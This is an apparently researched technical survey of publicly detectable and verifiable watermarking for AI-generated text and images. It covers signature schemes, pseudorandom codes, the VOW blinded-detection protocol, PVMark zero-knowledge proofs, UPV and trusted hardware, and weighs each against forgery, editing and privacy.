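This does not contradict the theorem that Fairoze and colleagues prove. The theorem rules out a forgery only when every run of text it shares with genuine output is shorter than the opening. In the experiments the opening was 16 or 32 characters, and a forger can easily reuse a few words of a chatbot's output. They note that a provider can adapt the scheme to require a longer overlap. An opening of several hundred words would make forgery much more awkward, since the forger would have to keep all of them, but it would also raise the minimum length again.

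Even with a long opening, someone could paste a genuine signed passage into their own document, so a good detector would show which passage carries the signature instead of returning one answer for the whole file.

### Pseudorandom codes

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced a second approach in 2024 with pseudorandom codes, which are error-correcting codes whose output looks random to anyone without the key. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, so a provider can replace those numbers with the output of such a code. The text then becomes a noisy copy of the code. Predictable words and later edits both introduce errors, and the decoder can tolerate a certain share of them.

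*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) sets out what a watermark of this kind should guarantee. The detector should almost never flag a text that was fixed in advance, and nobody without the key should be able to tell marked output from unmarked. A small number of edits should not defeat the detector, even if the editor knows the secret key. The last property is useful for a public detector because releasing the key would not make light editing more effective at removing the mark.

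The name "public-key pseudorandom code" is misleading here. As in public-key encryption, anyone can write the code with the public key, but reading it takes the secret key. A public detector needs the opposite, because everyone must be able to read the mark without being able to forge it. Christ and Gunn achieve this by using the code to carry a digital signature and letting everyone read the code. The code can then repair moderate damage to the signature's bits, which the scheme of Fairoze and colleagues mostly cannot do.

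However, the signature is still valid only for the exact words that were signed. If someone changes those words, the detector may recover the signature perfectly and find that it no longer matches the text. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) conclude in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* that the unforgeable schemes of Christ and Gunn and of Fairoze and colleagues both give up robustness, meaning that the mark does not survive edits. Pseudorandom codes allow a signature to be recovered from edited text, but they don't determine what should be signed.

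### DHMark: less to carry

*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, August 2026) puts much less into the text. The provider publishes a register of signed entries, each with a short 32-bit identifier, and the text only has to provide evidence for one entry. The identifier fixes the answers to 96 yes-or-no questions, each about a combination of three of its bits. Each token, together with the four before it, counts as a vote on one question, and the model is more likely to choose tokens that vote for the right answer. The detector takes the majority vote on each question and compares the answers with the register. A few wrong votes do not change the result, so the mark can survive edits that would destroy a hidden signature.

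Fu and colleagues tested 30 texts of 2,000 tokens from a small open model. The detector accepted all 30 before editing, and 29 after the researchers randomly replaced or deleted 10% of the tokens. With 500-token texts, it accepted all 30 unedited ones, 27 after random replacement and 24 after random deletion. These rates are good for a watermark meant for public checking, but the sample is so small that a single text changes each rate by over three percentage points. Fu and colleagues did not test paraphrasing, the most common way to remove a watermark.

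The false positive results are hard to believe. The detector accepts a text that agrees with a register entry on at least half of the questions. Unmarked text should agree on about half by chance, so about half of all unmarked texts should pass. None of the 30 did, which would happen less than once in a billion attempts. Fu and colleagues also tried a threshold of 30%, at which nearly every unmarked text should pass, and again none did. The detector also requires enough votes on enough different questions, but the unmarked texts typically had plenty. Some part of the prototype must work differently from the description, and the reported false positive rate of zero can't be relied on until someone finds out which part.

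The prototype also lacks the component that would make it a public-key watermark. Its design calls for votes that only the provider can compute but anyone can check, and Fu and colleagues used a placeholder for that step. They acknowledge that if anyone can work out how each token votes, anyone can write text that supports an existing register entry. The signatures prevent an attacker from inventing a new entry, but a forger who wants to blame the provider for a paragraph can use an existing one.

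The detector is also hard to use in practice because it requires the context in which the model wrote the text, including the prompt. A law firm that has only the memo does not know the prompt, and a provider could hardly publish its customers' prompts.

### Why tolerating edits conflicts with resisting forgery

A detector that tolerates edits must, by definition, accept texts that the provider's model never wrote. Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, turned this tension into an impossibility theorem. They measure the difference between two texts by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, and make two demands for some number d:

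- Robustness: the detector accepts every text that is at most d edits away from a genuine output.
- Soundness: the detector rejects every text that an attacker can produce at a distance of d edits or more from all the genuine outputs they have seen.

If someone makes exactly d edits to a genuine output, the first demand requires the detector to accept the result and the second requires the detector to reject it. A detector that gives a single yes or no cannot do both.

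The proof is valid, but it shows less than the word "impossibility" suggests. The contradiction arises only at a distance of exactly d, which both requirements cover. If a provider promises to accept texts up to 20 edits away and reject those at least 21 edits away, no text falls under both promises and the proof no longer works. The proof also doesn't depend on the detector being public, so it applies equally to a detector with a secret key. Nor does it refute the scheme of Fairoze and colleagues, which is required to accept texts that contain a long unbroken stretch of genuine output and to reject texts that share no stretch even as long as the opening. No text falls under both of those requirements either.

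No choice of d removes a deeper conflict, which is that the number of edits doesn't show how much the meaning has changed. If a chatbot writes that a company "is not liable" and somebody deletes "not", the edit distance is one, so any detector that tolerates a single deletion has to accept the altered sentence as the provider's. Most people would call that a forgery. A lawyer, however, may change 50 words of a memo for style without affecting what it says. To separate these cases, a detector would have to assess what the text means.

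Fan and colleagues propose a "dual" watermark that repeats one mark throughout the text and adds a signature at the end. The repeated mark survives edits, but the signature does not. If the detector finds both, the text is intact. If it finds only the repeated mark, they infer that the model wrote the text and someone has altered it. That inference is unsafe because the repeated mark comes from a public constant and a public hash function, so anyone can write text that contains it, just as with a published green-list key. Their soundness guarantee covers only the signature, so the public can reliably detect only unaltered text.

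### Accepting only what is close to the original

Lin and colleagues propose a more promising goal, a detector that accepts a text if and only if it is close to something the model wrote. They count a lightly edited output as genuine. They define a forgery as a text that passes the detector but is far from every genuine output the attacker has seen.

A provider can tie its signature to a text without storing every output by using a special kind of hash. The hash is a short summary of the text and, unlike an ordinary hash, it lets a detector work out whether another text differs from the original in only a few places. The provider signs the summary and hides the summary and signature in the model's output. The detector extracts them, checks the signature and tests whether the text it is given is close enough to the one the provider summarised. An attacker can move the hidden data into a different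 text, but that text will fail the comparison.

A stronger version of the scheme also addresses the missing "not", because its detector can recover the original wording of a stretch that someone has altered. A checker could then compare the two versions and judge whether the provider should answer for the altered one. That seems much better than hoping that a fixed limit on edits will match people's idea of a fair quotation.

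The construction remains theoretical, and it handles only replacements. If someone inserts or deletes a word, every later word shifts by one place, and a position-by-position comparison finds differences almost everywhere. Ordinary editing is largely insertions and deletions. The text also has to carry both a summary and a signature, and the signature alone takes hundreds of words.

Pictures have more room for hidden data, so this approach might work better for them. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scheme for images. The provider uses a neural network to compute an "embedding", a list of numbers that stays nearly the same when someone crops or compresses the picture. It signs the embedding and hides both the embedding and the signature in the picture. The detector computes a fresh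 embedding and compares it with the signed one. The paper proves that the scheme is robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable, provided that nobody can make two different pictures produce similar embeddings.

Current networks fall far short of that condition. Before any attack, one of the best networks ranked a pair of matching pictures as more similar than a pair of different ones 98.6% of the time. That figure fell to 5.7%, far worse than guessing, when Fairoze and colleagues altered the pictures by at most 4 steps on the 255-step scale for each colour value, which is hard to see. A forger could use the same technique to make a false picture match a genuine signed embedding. Networks that performed better in general also resisted the attack somewhat better, so resistance may improve as networks do.

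Fitting a signature into the watermark is a smaller problem. The shortest standard signature they considered takes 384 bits, while the image watermark they looked at held at most 200 before errors became significant. They expect capacity to grow. A provider could also hide only a reference number in the picture and keep the rest in an online database, but then nobody could check a picture while the database was offline.

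The difficulty is much the same for text and images. A public detector needs a public test of whether two things are similar, and an attacker can study that test for as long as they like. Cryptographers know how to make it infeasible to find two files with the same ordinary hash, but nobody yet knows how to make it as hard to fool a test of whether two images look alike or two texts mean the same thing.

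### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues judged in October 2026 that no cryptographic scheme was yet robust, fast and publicly checkable at once. They proposed a compromise that uses ordinary statistical watermarks and adapts an idea from 1990s video watermarking. The provider marks about half of the tokens with one key and the rest with another, then publishes the first key and keeps the second secret. Anyone can test for the public half of the mark. A forger can imitate that half but lacks the key to the other, so a forged text tends to score much higher on the public key than on the private one, and the provider can test for this imbalance.

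The compromise protects the provider better than it protects people who use the public detector. In one experiment, attackers who knew about the imbalance test and could see the public detector's score for every token edited about a fifth of the words in human-written texts. They fooled the public detector more than 99% of the time. The provider's full check missed between 29% and 45% of these forgeries, depending on how far the attackers pushed the public score.

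A website that answered only yes or no would give forgers hardly any help, but people would once again have to upload their texts. A detector that runs on the checker's own computer keeps the text private but reveals everything it calculates, which helps forgers. With a split key, the public can therefore have a check that is private or one that gives forgers little help, but not both. The provider still makes the final decision in a serious dispute.

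### What a checker gains and loses

With a working publicly detectable watermark, the law firm would need only the provider's authentic public key to test its memo on its own computer. It wouldn't have to reveal the memo or its interest in testing it, and nobody could refuse to run the test. A court or an opposing expert could repeat the test and get the same answer.

Checking for many providers at once would also become practical. If a hundred providers each ran a statistical detector with a 1% false positive rate, an unmarked text tested on all of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. With signatures, a hundred tests would add almost no false alarms. In experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, each test took about a hundredth of a second once the place to check was known.

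The firm would lose most of its chance of a positive result. If the memo were short, or if someone had corrected a single word in the wrong place, the detector would find nothing, and the firm would learn almost nothing from that. A statistical watermark survives that kind of editing much better. A provider could try to embed both, using the signature for public checks and the statistical mark for its own, but the two would have to share the same limited freedom in choosing words.

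Other people would lose some protection too. The provider could not prevent mass screening by employers, because it cannot impose a daily limit on software that runs on other people's computers. If the private key leaked, anyone could sign in the provider's name. The provider could switch to a new key, but nobody could be sure that a mark made with the old key was genuine unless they could show that the text existed before the leak.

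## Can a company test a text without reading it, and prove its answer honest?

A company can test a text without reading it and prove its answer honest, at least in a prototype. Luan and colleagues built a detection protocol, VOW, in which the company keeps its secret key, never sees the text and has to prove that it used the right key. VOW works on passages of 200 tokens, while a hidden signature needs about 1,000.

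Privacy and proof are separate guarantees, and a provider could offer only one. It could test a scrambled text and then lie about the result, or it could read the whole text and prove that its answer is correct. The law firm wants both for its memo. A newspaper checking a published speech needs only the proof, because the speech isn't secret.

Proof matters because a provider could lie about the result. Brimhall, Weller and colleagues point out in *A Waterlog for Detecting and Tracing Synthetic Text from Large Language Models* that a provider whose model wrote something harmful may deny finding its watermark, and that it can also claim a watermark that isn't there. The EU Code mentions signed detection reports, but a signature would show who gave the answer, not whether it is right.

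### How VOW works

VOW uses a modified green-list watermark. The original scheme shuffles the whole vocabulary into lists at every position. Testing privately whether a token is on such a list takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large, so Luan and colleagues determine each token's colour separately. A keyed function takes a token and the two before it, and returns a random-looking number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.5, the token is green in that context. The detector then needs only one number per position.

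A check runs as follows:

1. Before it marks any text, the provider publishes a signed setup record. The record contains a public key that corresponds to the secret watermark key. It also fixes how to split a text into tokens, which statistical test to use and what false positive rate to accept, and it states which outputs the provider says it marks.
2. The checker's software lists every distinct combination of a token and its context in the text.
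3. The software scrambles, or "blinds", each combination with a fresh random number and sends the results to the provider.
4. The provider applies its secret key to the blinded values and sends them back with a proof.
5. The software checks the proof against the public key in the setup record, and stops if the proof fails.
6. The software removes the blinding, counts the green combinations and calculates a p-value, which is the probability that unmarked text would contain at least that many.

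For n combinations, of which g are green, and an expected green share γ, the p-value is

p = Σ C(n, k) γᵏ (1 − γ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from g to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The result is positive if p is no higher than the agreed false positive rate. With γ = 0.5 and a rate of 1 in 100,000, a text with 200 distinct combinations needs at least 131 green ones.

All the counting happens on the checker's computer, so the provider doesn't learn the result and can't refuse to answer because the result doesn't suit it.

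### Blinding with small numbers

Steps 3, 4 and 6 rely on oblivious evaluation, in which a key holder computes a keyed function on an input it cannot see. The computation uses modular arithmetic. Working modulo 23, for example, means replacing every result with its remainder after division by 23.

Suppose the checker's software hashes one combination to the number 4, and the provider's secret key is 3. The checker needs 4³ but doesn't want to reveal the 4.

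- The checker picks a random blinding exponent, 5, and calculates 4⁵ = 1,024. The remainder is 12, and the checker sends 12 to the provider.
- The provider raises 12 to the power of its key. 12³ = 1,728, which leaves 3, and the provider returns 3.
- The checker raises 3 to the power of 9. 3⁹ = 19,683, which leaves 18.

This is the right answer, because 4³ = 64 also leaves 18. The exponent 9 undoes the exponent 5 because 5 × 9 = 45 and the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so 4⁴⁵ leaves the same remainder as 4. The provider can apply its key while the blinding is still in place because the order in which the two sides apply their exponents doesn't affect the result.

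The provider sees only the 12. It would also have received 12 if the hashed input had been 9 and the blinding exponent 2, since 9² = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. In this example, each of the ten possible hashed inputs gives 12 with exactly one of the ten possible blinding exponents. All ten inputs are equally likely, so the provider could not work out the right one even with unlimited computing power.

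In VOW, the checker then hashes the 18 together with the original combination to get the number between 0 and 1. With numbers this small, the checker could find the provider's key by trying every exponent. The real system uses numbers of more than 70 digits, and there is no known practical way to find the key with today's computers.

### Proving that the provider used the right key

A dishonest provider could use a different key in step 4. The colours would then be random, and a marked text would look unmarked. The public key prevents this. The provider made it by raising a publicly known number to the power of its secret key. If the known number is 2, the public key in the example is 2³ = 8. An honest provider uses the same exponent to turn 2 into 8 and 12 into 3, and the proof shows that the two exponents are equal without revealing them.

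The provider proves its honesty by answering a question it can't predict. It first commits to a random number, then receives the question and must give one answer that fits both pairs of numbers. A provider that used the same key for both pairs can answer any question, but one that used two different keys can answer at most one, and the real system has far too many possible questions for a lucky guess. A hash function generates the question from the earlier values, so the checker doesn't need to send it.

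In the small example, the provider picks the random number 7 and publishes 2⁷ and 12⁷ modulo 23, which are 13 and 16. Suppose the question is 2. The provider multiplies it by the key and adds the random 7, which hides the key in the answer. The result is 2 × 3 + 7 = 13, or 2 after subtracting 11. The checker confirms that 2² equals 13 × 8² and that 12² equals 16 × 3², both modulo 23.

A single 64-byte proof covers every combination in the text. It passes or fails as a whole, so a failed proof doesn't show which value was wrong. If it fails, the checker discards the entire reply.

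This is the best-established part of VOW. It follows an internet specification from 2023, and Privacy Pass, a system that lets people get past website challenges anonymously, uses the same kind of function.

### A result that a court can repeat

The checker keeps a record of the exchange, including the blinding numbers. Anyone who later receives the text, this record and the provider's setup record can repeat the calculation and reach the same result without having the secret key or contacting the provider. The firm decides who sees the memo. For a court, this record would be much better evidence than a letter from the provider, because the other side's expert could check every step.

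The record doesn't prove that the firm tested the right thing. A firm that hoped for a negative result could submit a short excerpt, in which a watermark is harder to detect. One that hoped for a positive result could test the memo against many setup records and show the court only the one that passed. Luan and colleagues therefore want an organisation to commit to the text and the setup record before it runs the test.

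### How well it works

Luan and colleagues tested VOW with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. At a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, VOW detected 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens and 93.6% of those of 100 tokens. It flagged six of a million unmarked texts, compared with about ten expected at the nominal rate. At the same setting, one version of the ordinary green-list detector flagged 136, which shows that a detector's actual false positive rate can be much higher than advertised.

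Checking a text of 500 tokens took 62 milliseconds of computation, excluding network time. That is about half as long as the faster of the two ordinary green-list detectors took in the same test. The two sides exchange about 13.5 times as much data as the text contains, or roughly a quarter of a megabyte for a 3,000-word memo.

Writing the text takes more computing because the keyed function is slower than an ordinary one. A naive version would have to evaluate it for every token in the vocabulary before choosing each word. Luan and colleagues avoid this by having the model draw a token in the usual way and keep it if it is green. If it is red, the model keeps it with a probability of only about 5% and otherwise draws again. This gives exactly the same probabilities as adding the green bonus to every token, and it takes about 1.9 draws per token on average. But when the model wrote 32 texts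 at once, the time per token rose from 33 to 80 milliseconds, compared with 41 for the ordinary green-list scheme. A provider would need this extra computing for every answer, although hardly anyone will ever check most of them. The extra computing seems a bigger obstacle than running the detector, though a large provider could probably reduce it.

The watermark also made the model slightly worse at precise tasks. Its score fell from 81% to 78% on school maths problems and from 55% to 50% on programming tasks. The ordinary green-list schemes lowered scores more in the same tests, so the cryptography is probably not the cause. With a smaller bonus for green tokens, the model scored 54% on programming, and VOW still detected 98.7% of marked texts.

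VOW survives paraphrasing no better than other watermarks do. When Luan and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.6 Luna, paraphrase the watermarked texts, VOW detected fewer than 10% of them, even when they relaxed the false positive rate to 1%. When software instead replaced 30% of the nouns, verbs and similar words with synonyms, VOW still detected more than 85% of the longer texts.

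This is one reason Luan and colleagues designed VOW for organisations that audit their own documents. An employee who pastes in a chatbot's answer may not bother to disguise it, but an opponent in a lawsuit who wants to hide having used one can have the memo paraphrased.

### What VOW still reveals and assumes

The provider can still see who is asking, when, and roughly how long the text is. A firm could disguise the length by sending decoy requests, but hiding the fact that it is checking something would be harder.

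The provider can also refuse to answer. Because it doesn't know what the text contains, it can only base a refusal on who is asking, when and how much. This helps someone whose document would embarrass the provider, but not someone the provider refuses to serve at all.

A positive result points to the provider's model only if the provider uses the key as it declared. If an employee copied the key and marked other text with it, every proof would still pass. A provider could also publish the public key for one secret key and mark its text with another, in which case its proofs would all be valid but its detector would find nothing. Checkers can catch this by testing text they request from the model, but they would have to keep sampling, because a provider could mark only some of its output.

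Luan and colleagues also found that someone without the key can produce a text that tests positive by consulting the detector while writing it. An ordinary detection service can look for suspicious patterns in the texts people submit. VOW's blinding hides those texts, so the provider has to rely on limiting how much each user may check. VOW therefore seems better suited to a service with known users than to one open to everybody, and it may give the provider a stronger reason to choose those users carefully.

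VOW doesn't work with Claude's watermark, because it covers only green-list schemes and Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. Like green-list detectors, the SynthID-Text detector depends on a keyed function of each token and the few before it, so a similar protocol seems possible, but Luan and colleagues have not built one. Any provider that adopted VOW would have to change how it marks text, and VOW could not test text its models wrote before the change.

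### PVMark: proof without privacy

*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) lets a company prove that its answer is honest, but not test a text without reading it. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. The paper's main example is a company that sues over a stolen model. To convince the court that a text carries its watermark, the company would normally have to disclose its key and risk a leak.

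With PVMark, the provider first publishes a commitment to its key, in practice a hash. The hash doesn't reveal the key, but it stops the provider from switching keys later to get a result it prefers. To test a text, the provider runs its detector and produces a proof of a statement such as "I know a key with the published hash, and under that key this text contains 140 green tokens." Everything else needed to compute the score is public, so anyone can calculate it from that count.

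To make such a proof, the provider has to express the whole detector as equations. PVMark splits the detector into three steps: hashing, comparing each hash with a threshold, and adding up the results. Common hash functions such as SHA-256 take a lot of computation to prove because they rearrange individual bits, so PVMark uses hash functions designed for zero-knowledge proofs. It also replaces the shuffled green list with a threshold test much like VOW's. As with VOW, the provider has to use the modified watermark when it generates the text.

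PVMark covers three watermarking schemes: the one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, SynthID-Text, and Segment-Watermark, which can hide a short message such as the name of a model's owner. So unlike VOW, PVMark has been adapted to the type of watermark that Claude and Gemini use.

Making a proof takes longer than checking one. The detector repeats the same steps for every token, so Duan and colleagues speed up proving by first folding many repetitions into one. For a text of 2,000 tokens, their fastest version made a proof in about 30 seconds with the green-list scheme and about 175 seconds with SynthID-Text. Checking a proof took no more than two seconds. With the green-list scheme, proofs for a 200-token text were between 0.8 and 14 kilobytes.

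Three minutes per proof would be acceptable in a lawsuit, but a server that handled one SynthID-Text proof at a time could complete only about 500 a day, far too few for a popular public website. The provider could answer most questions without a proof and produce one only when somebody disputes the result.

Other methods may be much faster. *Proving AI Authorship Without Revealing the Watermark* (2026), a post by the blockchain engineering company Nethermind about its own system, reports taking 305 to 455 milliseconds on a desktop processor to make and check the proofs for texts of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The system builds on green-list watermarks and can also prove that a watermark is absent, which a provider needs when someone falsely accuses its model of writing a text. The construction differs from PVMark's, so the speeds aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that slow proofs need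 not be a lasting problem.

With either system, the provider has to read the text to run the detector, and anyone who checks the proof has to read it too. PVMark would expose the law firm's memo to more people than an ordinary detector would, because the firm would have to show it to everyone it wanted to convince. VOW has the same drawback in court, but not when the firm only wants an answer for itself.

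PVMark reveals less about the watermark than VOW, which gives the checker the colour of every combination in the text. PVMark reveals only the total, but even that gives away more than a yes or no, and Milis and colleagues found that detailed scores help attackers most. Nethermind's system proves that the number of green tokens exceeds the threshold, which seems safer to publish.

Duan and colleagues argue that the commitment stops an owner from denying that its model wrote a harmful text by testing the text with the wrong key. But this works only if the owner committed to the key its model uses. The zero-knowledge proof covers the detector, not the model, so checkers would also have to sample the model's output here.

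### How the approaches compare

The table sets both protocols beside an ordinary detection service and the publicly detectable signature of Fairoze and colleagues.

| | Ordinary service | VOW | PVMark | Hidden signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider sees the text | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Checker can verify the result | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Others can verify it later | No | Yes, if they see the text | Yes, if they see the text | Yes, if they see the text |
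| Provider can refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Length needed | About 200 tokens | About 200 tokens | Same as the underlying watermark | About 1,000 tokens |
| Survives light editing | Often | Often | Same as the underlying watermark | Rarely |
| Time per check | Under a second | Under a second, plus network time | 30 to 175 seconds for 2,000 tokens | Under a second |

Of the four methods, only a hidden signature prevents the provider from deciding who gets access. VOW is the only one that can test short texts privately, so it is clearly the best choice for a confidential document of a page or less, if the provider agrees to run it.

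Luan and colleagues also tested the hidden signature and got far worse text than its designers had reported. The marked model wrote near-gibberish and solved about 1% of the school maths problems. This may be due more to the settings than to the scheme, because another watermark, which is supposed to leave the model's word probabilities unchanged, also fell to about 2% in the same test.

Providers could also prove the results of log searches. Brimhall and colleagues propose that a provider add a fingerprint of every output to a log and publish a short digest that fixes the log's contents. Public logs of website certificates already work in a similar way. When somebody asks about a text, the provider has to prove that the log does or doesn't contain something similar. But whoever runs the search needs the text or its fingerprint, and the proof means little if the provider left an output out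 of the log.

### Pictures and sound

VOW takes little computation because a green-list detector consists of many small, separate calculations, which the provider can do one at a time without seeing the text. Many image detectors are neural networks that process the whole picture at once, and running a large network on an image the provider can't see is much harder.

Methods for proving a detector's answer honest are more advanced than methods for testing content without seeing it. *Provable Watermark Extraction*, a 2025 workshop paper by Bagad, Domb and colleagues, presents a zero-knowledge proof for Stable Signature, an image watermark from Meta. The owner publishes a commitment to the detector network's internal numbers and later proves that this network found the watermark in a given picture. This keeps the network secret but not the picture. One proof took 5.4 minutes on a powerful desktop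 computer for a thumbnail-sized picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Bagad and colleagues expect to reduce this time significantly.

*ZK-WAGON* (2025) describes an image generator that hides a zero-knowledge proof in the least significant bits of a picture's colour values. The proof shows that a particular model made the picture, and anyone can extract it and check it with a public key, without involving the provider. But the check also compares a hash of the picture with one in the proof, and ordinary JPEG compression would scramble the hidden bits. The proof therefore behaves more like a signature than a watermark, and a picture that has passed through social media would probably fail the check.

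Encryption can hide the picture from whoever checks it. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) compares a fingerprint of the picture with a database of fingerprints while the data stay encrypted. The method uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, and divides control over decryption among several parties. This protects confidential pictures, but because the method searches a database instead of looking for a watermark, it can't recognise a picture that nobody registered. It is unreasonable, according to the paper, to expect every picture on the internet to be registered, so the method uses a classifier for the rest. Encryption alone also doesn't prove that the database operator did the calculation correctly.

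Si, Lin and Chen (2026), in *TIM*, combine a "blind" watermark with a zero-knowledge proof of ownership. In watermarking, "blind" usually means that the detector works without the original, unmarked file. The detector's owner may still see the file under test.

Researchers have worked on zero-knowledge detectors for multimedia files since at least 2001, according to Luan and colleagues, but those detectors also require both sides to know the file. None of the newer systems described here handles AI-generated sound. A journalist with a confidential recording therefore has no obvious equivalent of VOW, even as a prototype.

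### Has any provider deployed this?

A company apparently cannot test a text without reading it and also prove its answer honest. Google's public detector works on uploaded files, and Anthropic mentions neither blinding nor proofs on the help page for its text detector. Anthropic also offers the Claude Content Checker, which runs in the browser so that the file never leaves the user's device, according to *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but this tool reads only signed metadata.

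As a much simpler first step than VOW or PVMark, a provider could publish a hash of its current watermark key mixed with secret random data. This would cost almost nothing and wouldn't change how its models write. If a dispute later reached a court, the provider could show the key in confidence to an independent expert, who could confirm that it matched the hash and then run the detector. The expert would have to read the text and keep the key secret, so this method protects the text and the key less well than cryptography could. But it would prevent the provider from picking a different key after seeing the disputed text.

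## Can the check run on the checker's own machine?

An organisation can run some checks without sending a file anywhere. It can look for a watermark it added with its own key, or run a classifier. It can't test for the watermarks in Claude's, ChatGPT's or Gemini's text, because the companies keep those keys secret. A public-key watermark would make that possible for long texts. For shorter ones, a provider could release a trained network to use in place of the key, or lock the key inside hardware the checker can't open.

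### A detector made to be given away

UPV, which Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) propose in *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models*, is a green-list watermark with two neural networks. One network marks text and stays with the provider, and the other detects the mark and can go to anyone. The provider sets it up as follows:

1. The marking network looks at five tokens at a time and decides whether the last one is green. The language model then favours green tokens as usual.
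2. The provider generates 10,000 random strings of tokens, which needn't make sense. It counts the green tokens in each string with the marking network and labels the string "marked" if the count is high enough.
3. The provider trains the detection network on the strings and their labels. This network takes in a whole text and returns one answer. Nobody tells it the colour of any single token.
4. The provider publishes the detection network.

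Liu and colleagues tested this on 200-token passages from three small open models. The detection network missed between 0.4% and 4.7% of the marked passages and wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of the human-written ones, which is nearly as good as counting green tokens with the marking network. When Luan and colleagues compared UPV with their own protocol, UPV took under 8 milliseconds to check 500 tokens.

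Marking with UPV was much slower in their tests, taking about 11 seconds per token with 32 texts in progress at once, because it examined the whole vocabulary for each token. Liu and colleagues had examined only the 20 most likely tokens, which added about a millisecond. UPV's prose also scored as far less natural than VOW's when measured with another language model, although the two did about equally well on maths and programming tasks.

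The error rate is harder to control than in an ordinary green-list detector. For two of the three models, Liu and colleagues set the threshold at z = 1. By the usual formula, about 16% of unmarked texts should exceed that threshold, but fewer than 1% did. The formula evidently doesn't describe this watermark, so a provider can find the rate only by measuring it. When Luan and colleagues tested UPV on a million unmarked texts, it flagged 1,748, or about 17 per 10,000, compared with 0.3 per 10,000 for a green-list detector at z = 4.

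Luan and colleagues also object that nothing cryptographic ties the detection network to the marking procedure. If a provider released a network that missed the output of one of its products, by accident or on purpose, the checker would simply get a negative result. The provider could sign the program, but the signature would only show that everyone had received the same one. As with VOW, checkers would have to sample the model's output to find out whether the network detects it.

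### What the provider gives away with it

UPV's name includes the word "unforgeable", but the evidence that nobody can forge the mark is experimental. Liu and colleagues tried to train a copy of the marking network from the detection network's outputs. The attack worked when the marking network used very few tokens at a time, but did no better than guessing when the network used more.

The provider must publish the part of the marking network that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the detector shares those layers. Liu and colleagues found that a detector trained without them was nearly useless. For GPT-2 on web text, it missed more than 99% of the marked passages.

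A forger may not need to learn the rule. With the detection network on their own computer, they can change a word, run the network again, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. Liu and colleagues tested only attacks that try to work out which tokens are green. For watermark removal, they explicitly assume that the attacker has no detector, because having one would make removal easy. That assumption fails once the provider publishes the detector.

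Milis and colleagues found that when attackers could see every token's score, their success at forging one green-list watermark by rephrasing rose from 0.4% to 79%, and removal by rephrasing succeeded almost every time. Showing only an overall score gives little protection, because an attacker can estimate a token's score by removing the token and seeing how the total changes. The exact figures may not apply to UPV, which differs from the watermarks in that experiment, but a published network exposes at least an overall score.

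Fixing one weakness could also make another worse. Liu and colleagues report that UPV survived rewriting by GPT-3.5 fairly well, but they tested this only with marking networks that looked at one or two tokens, the settings in which its rule is easiest to learn. Looking at more tokens makes the rule harder to learn, but each edit then disturbs more of the signal.

The music industry faced the same problem decades ago. *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarking 3D scenes, describes how the Secure Digital Music Initiative let outsiders query a detector like the one planned for music players. The attackers had no unmarked originals or description of the method, but the detector's answers often helped them evade it.

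A provider could limit the damage by giving different checkers different keys. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) proposes detection keys that work only on outputs with certain attributes. At an academic conference, for example, the person in charge of one subject area could test submissions in that area and learn nothing about the others. If the key leaked, the harm would stay within that area. The scheme can't stop someone from misusing the key on submissions they are allowed to test. A provider might reasonably give a hospital such a key for text that the provider's model wrote under the hospital's account. That seems safer than asking the provider for a detector that works on everything it has marked.

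### Marking one's own output

An organisation that runs its own model can choose a secret number as its key, use it to watermark everything the model writes, and keep the detector on its own servers. The provider of the watermarking method shares only the code.

Google DeepMind made the code of SynthID-Text public in October 2024, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). The code alone isn't enough to test for Gemini's watermark. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) points out that a detector also needs the configuration used to generate the text, and that for deployed models Google makes it available only by application. OpenAI's promised release of textGrain would have the same limit. TextGrain's first author told 樊 that it changes how a model draws its words without changing the model's training. Other organisations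 should therefore be able to add it to models they already have.

Meta publishes watermarking tools for images, video, sound and text under a licence that allows almost any use. Several can mark existing content, whichever model made it. For text, Meta's *Text Seal* inserts the mark while a language model rephrases the passage. Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025) describes a system that runs about as well on ordinary processors as on graphics chips.

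So a hospital could mark text from an outside chatbot too, if the text passes through its own systems first. But I would be wary of rephrasing a clinical note for this purpose.

 A single changed word can alter a dose or a diagnosis.

The detector also recognises only content the organisation has marked. If a nurse pastes in an answer from a chatbot on a personal phone, the hospital's detector won't flag it. Because the hospital holds the secret key, a patient's lawyer would have to trust the hospital's result, just as the hospital would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

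Downloaded tools for images and sound also carry a risk of forgery. Anyone can download the same networks and probably copy the mark, so an organisation worried about this would do better to train its own networks.

### Sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner can't normally read it. For watermark detection, the provider would send its key to the enclave and the checker would send the file. The enclave would run the detector, return a yes or no, and erase the key and the file.

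Each side first needs to know that the enclave runs the agreed program and not one that copies its secrets. The processor shows this through attestation:

1. It hashes the program loaded into the enclave.
2. It signs the hash with a private key that traces back to the chip maker.
3. The provider and the checker each verify the signature and compare the hash with that of the program they have both inspected.
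4. If everything matches, each opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

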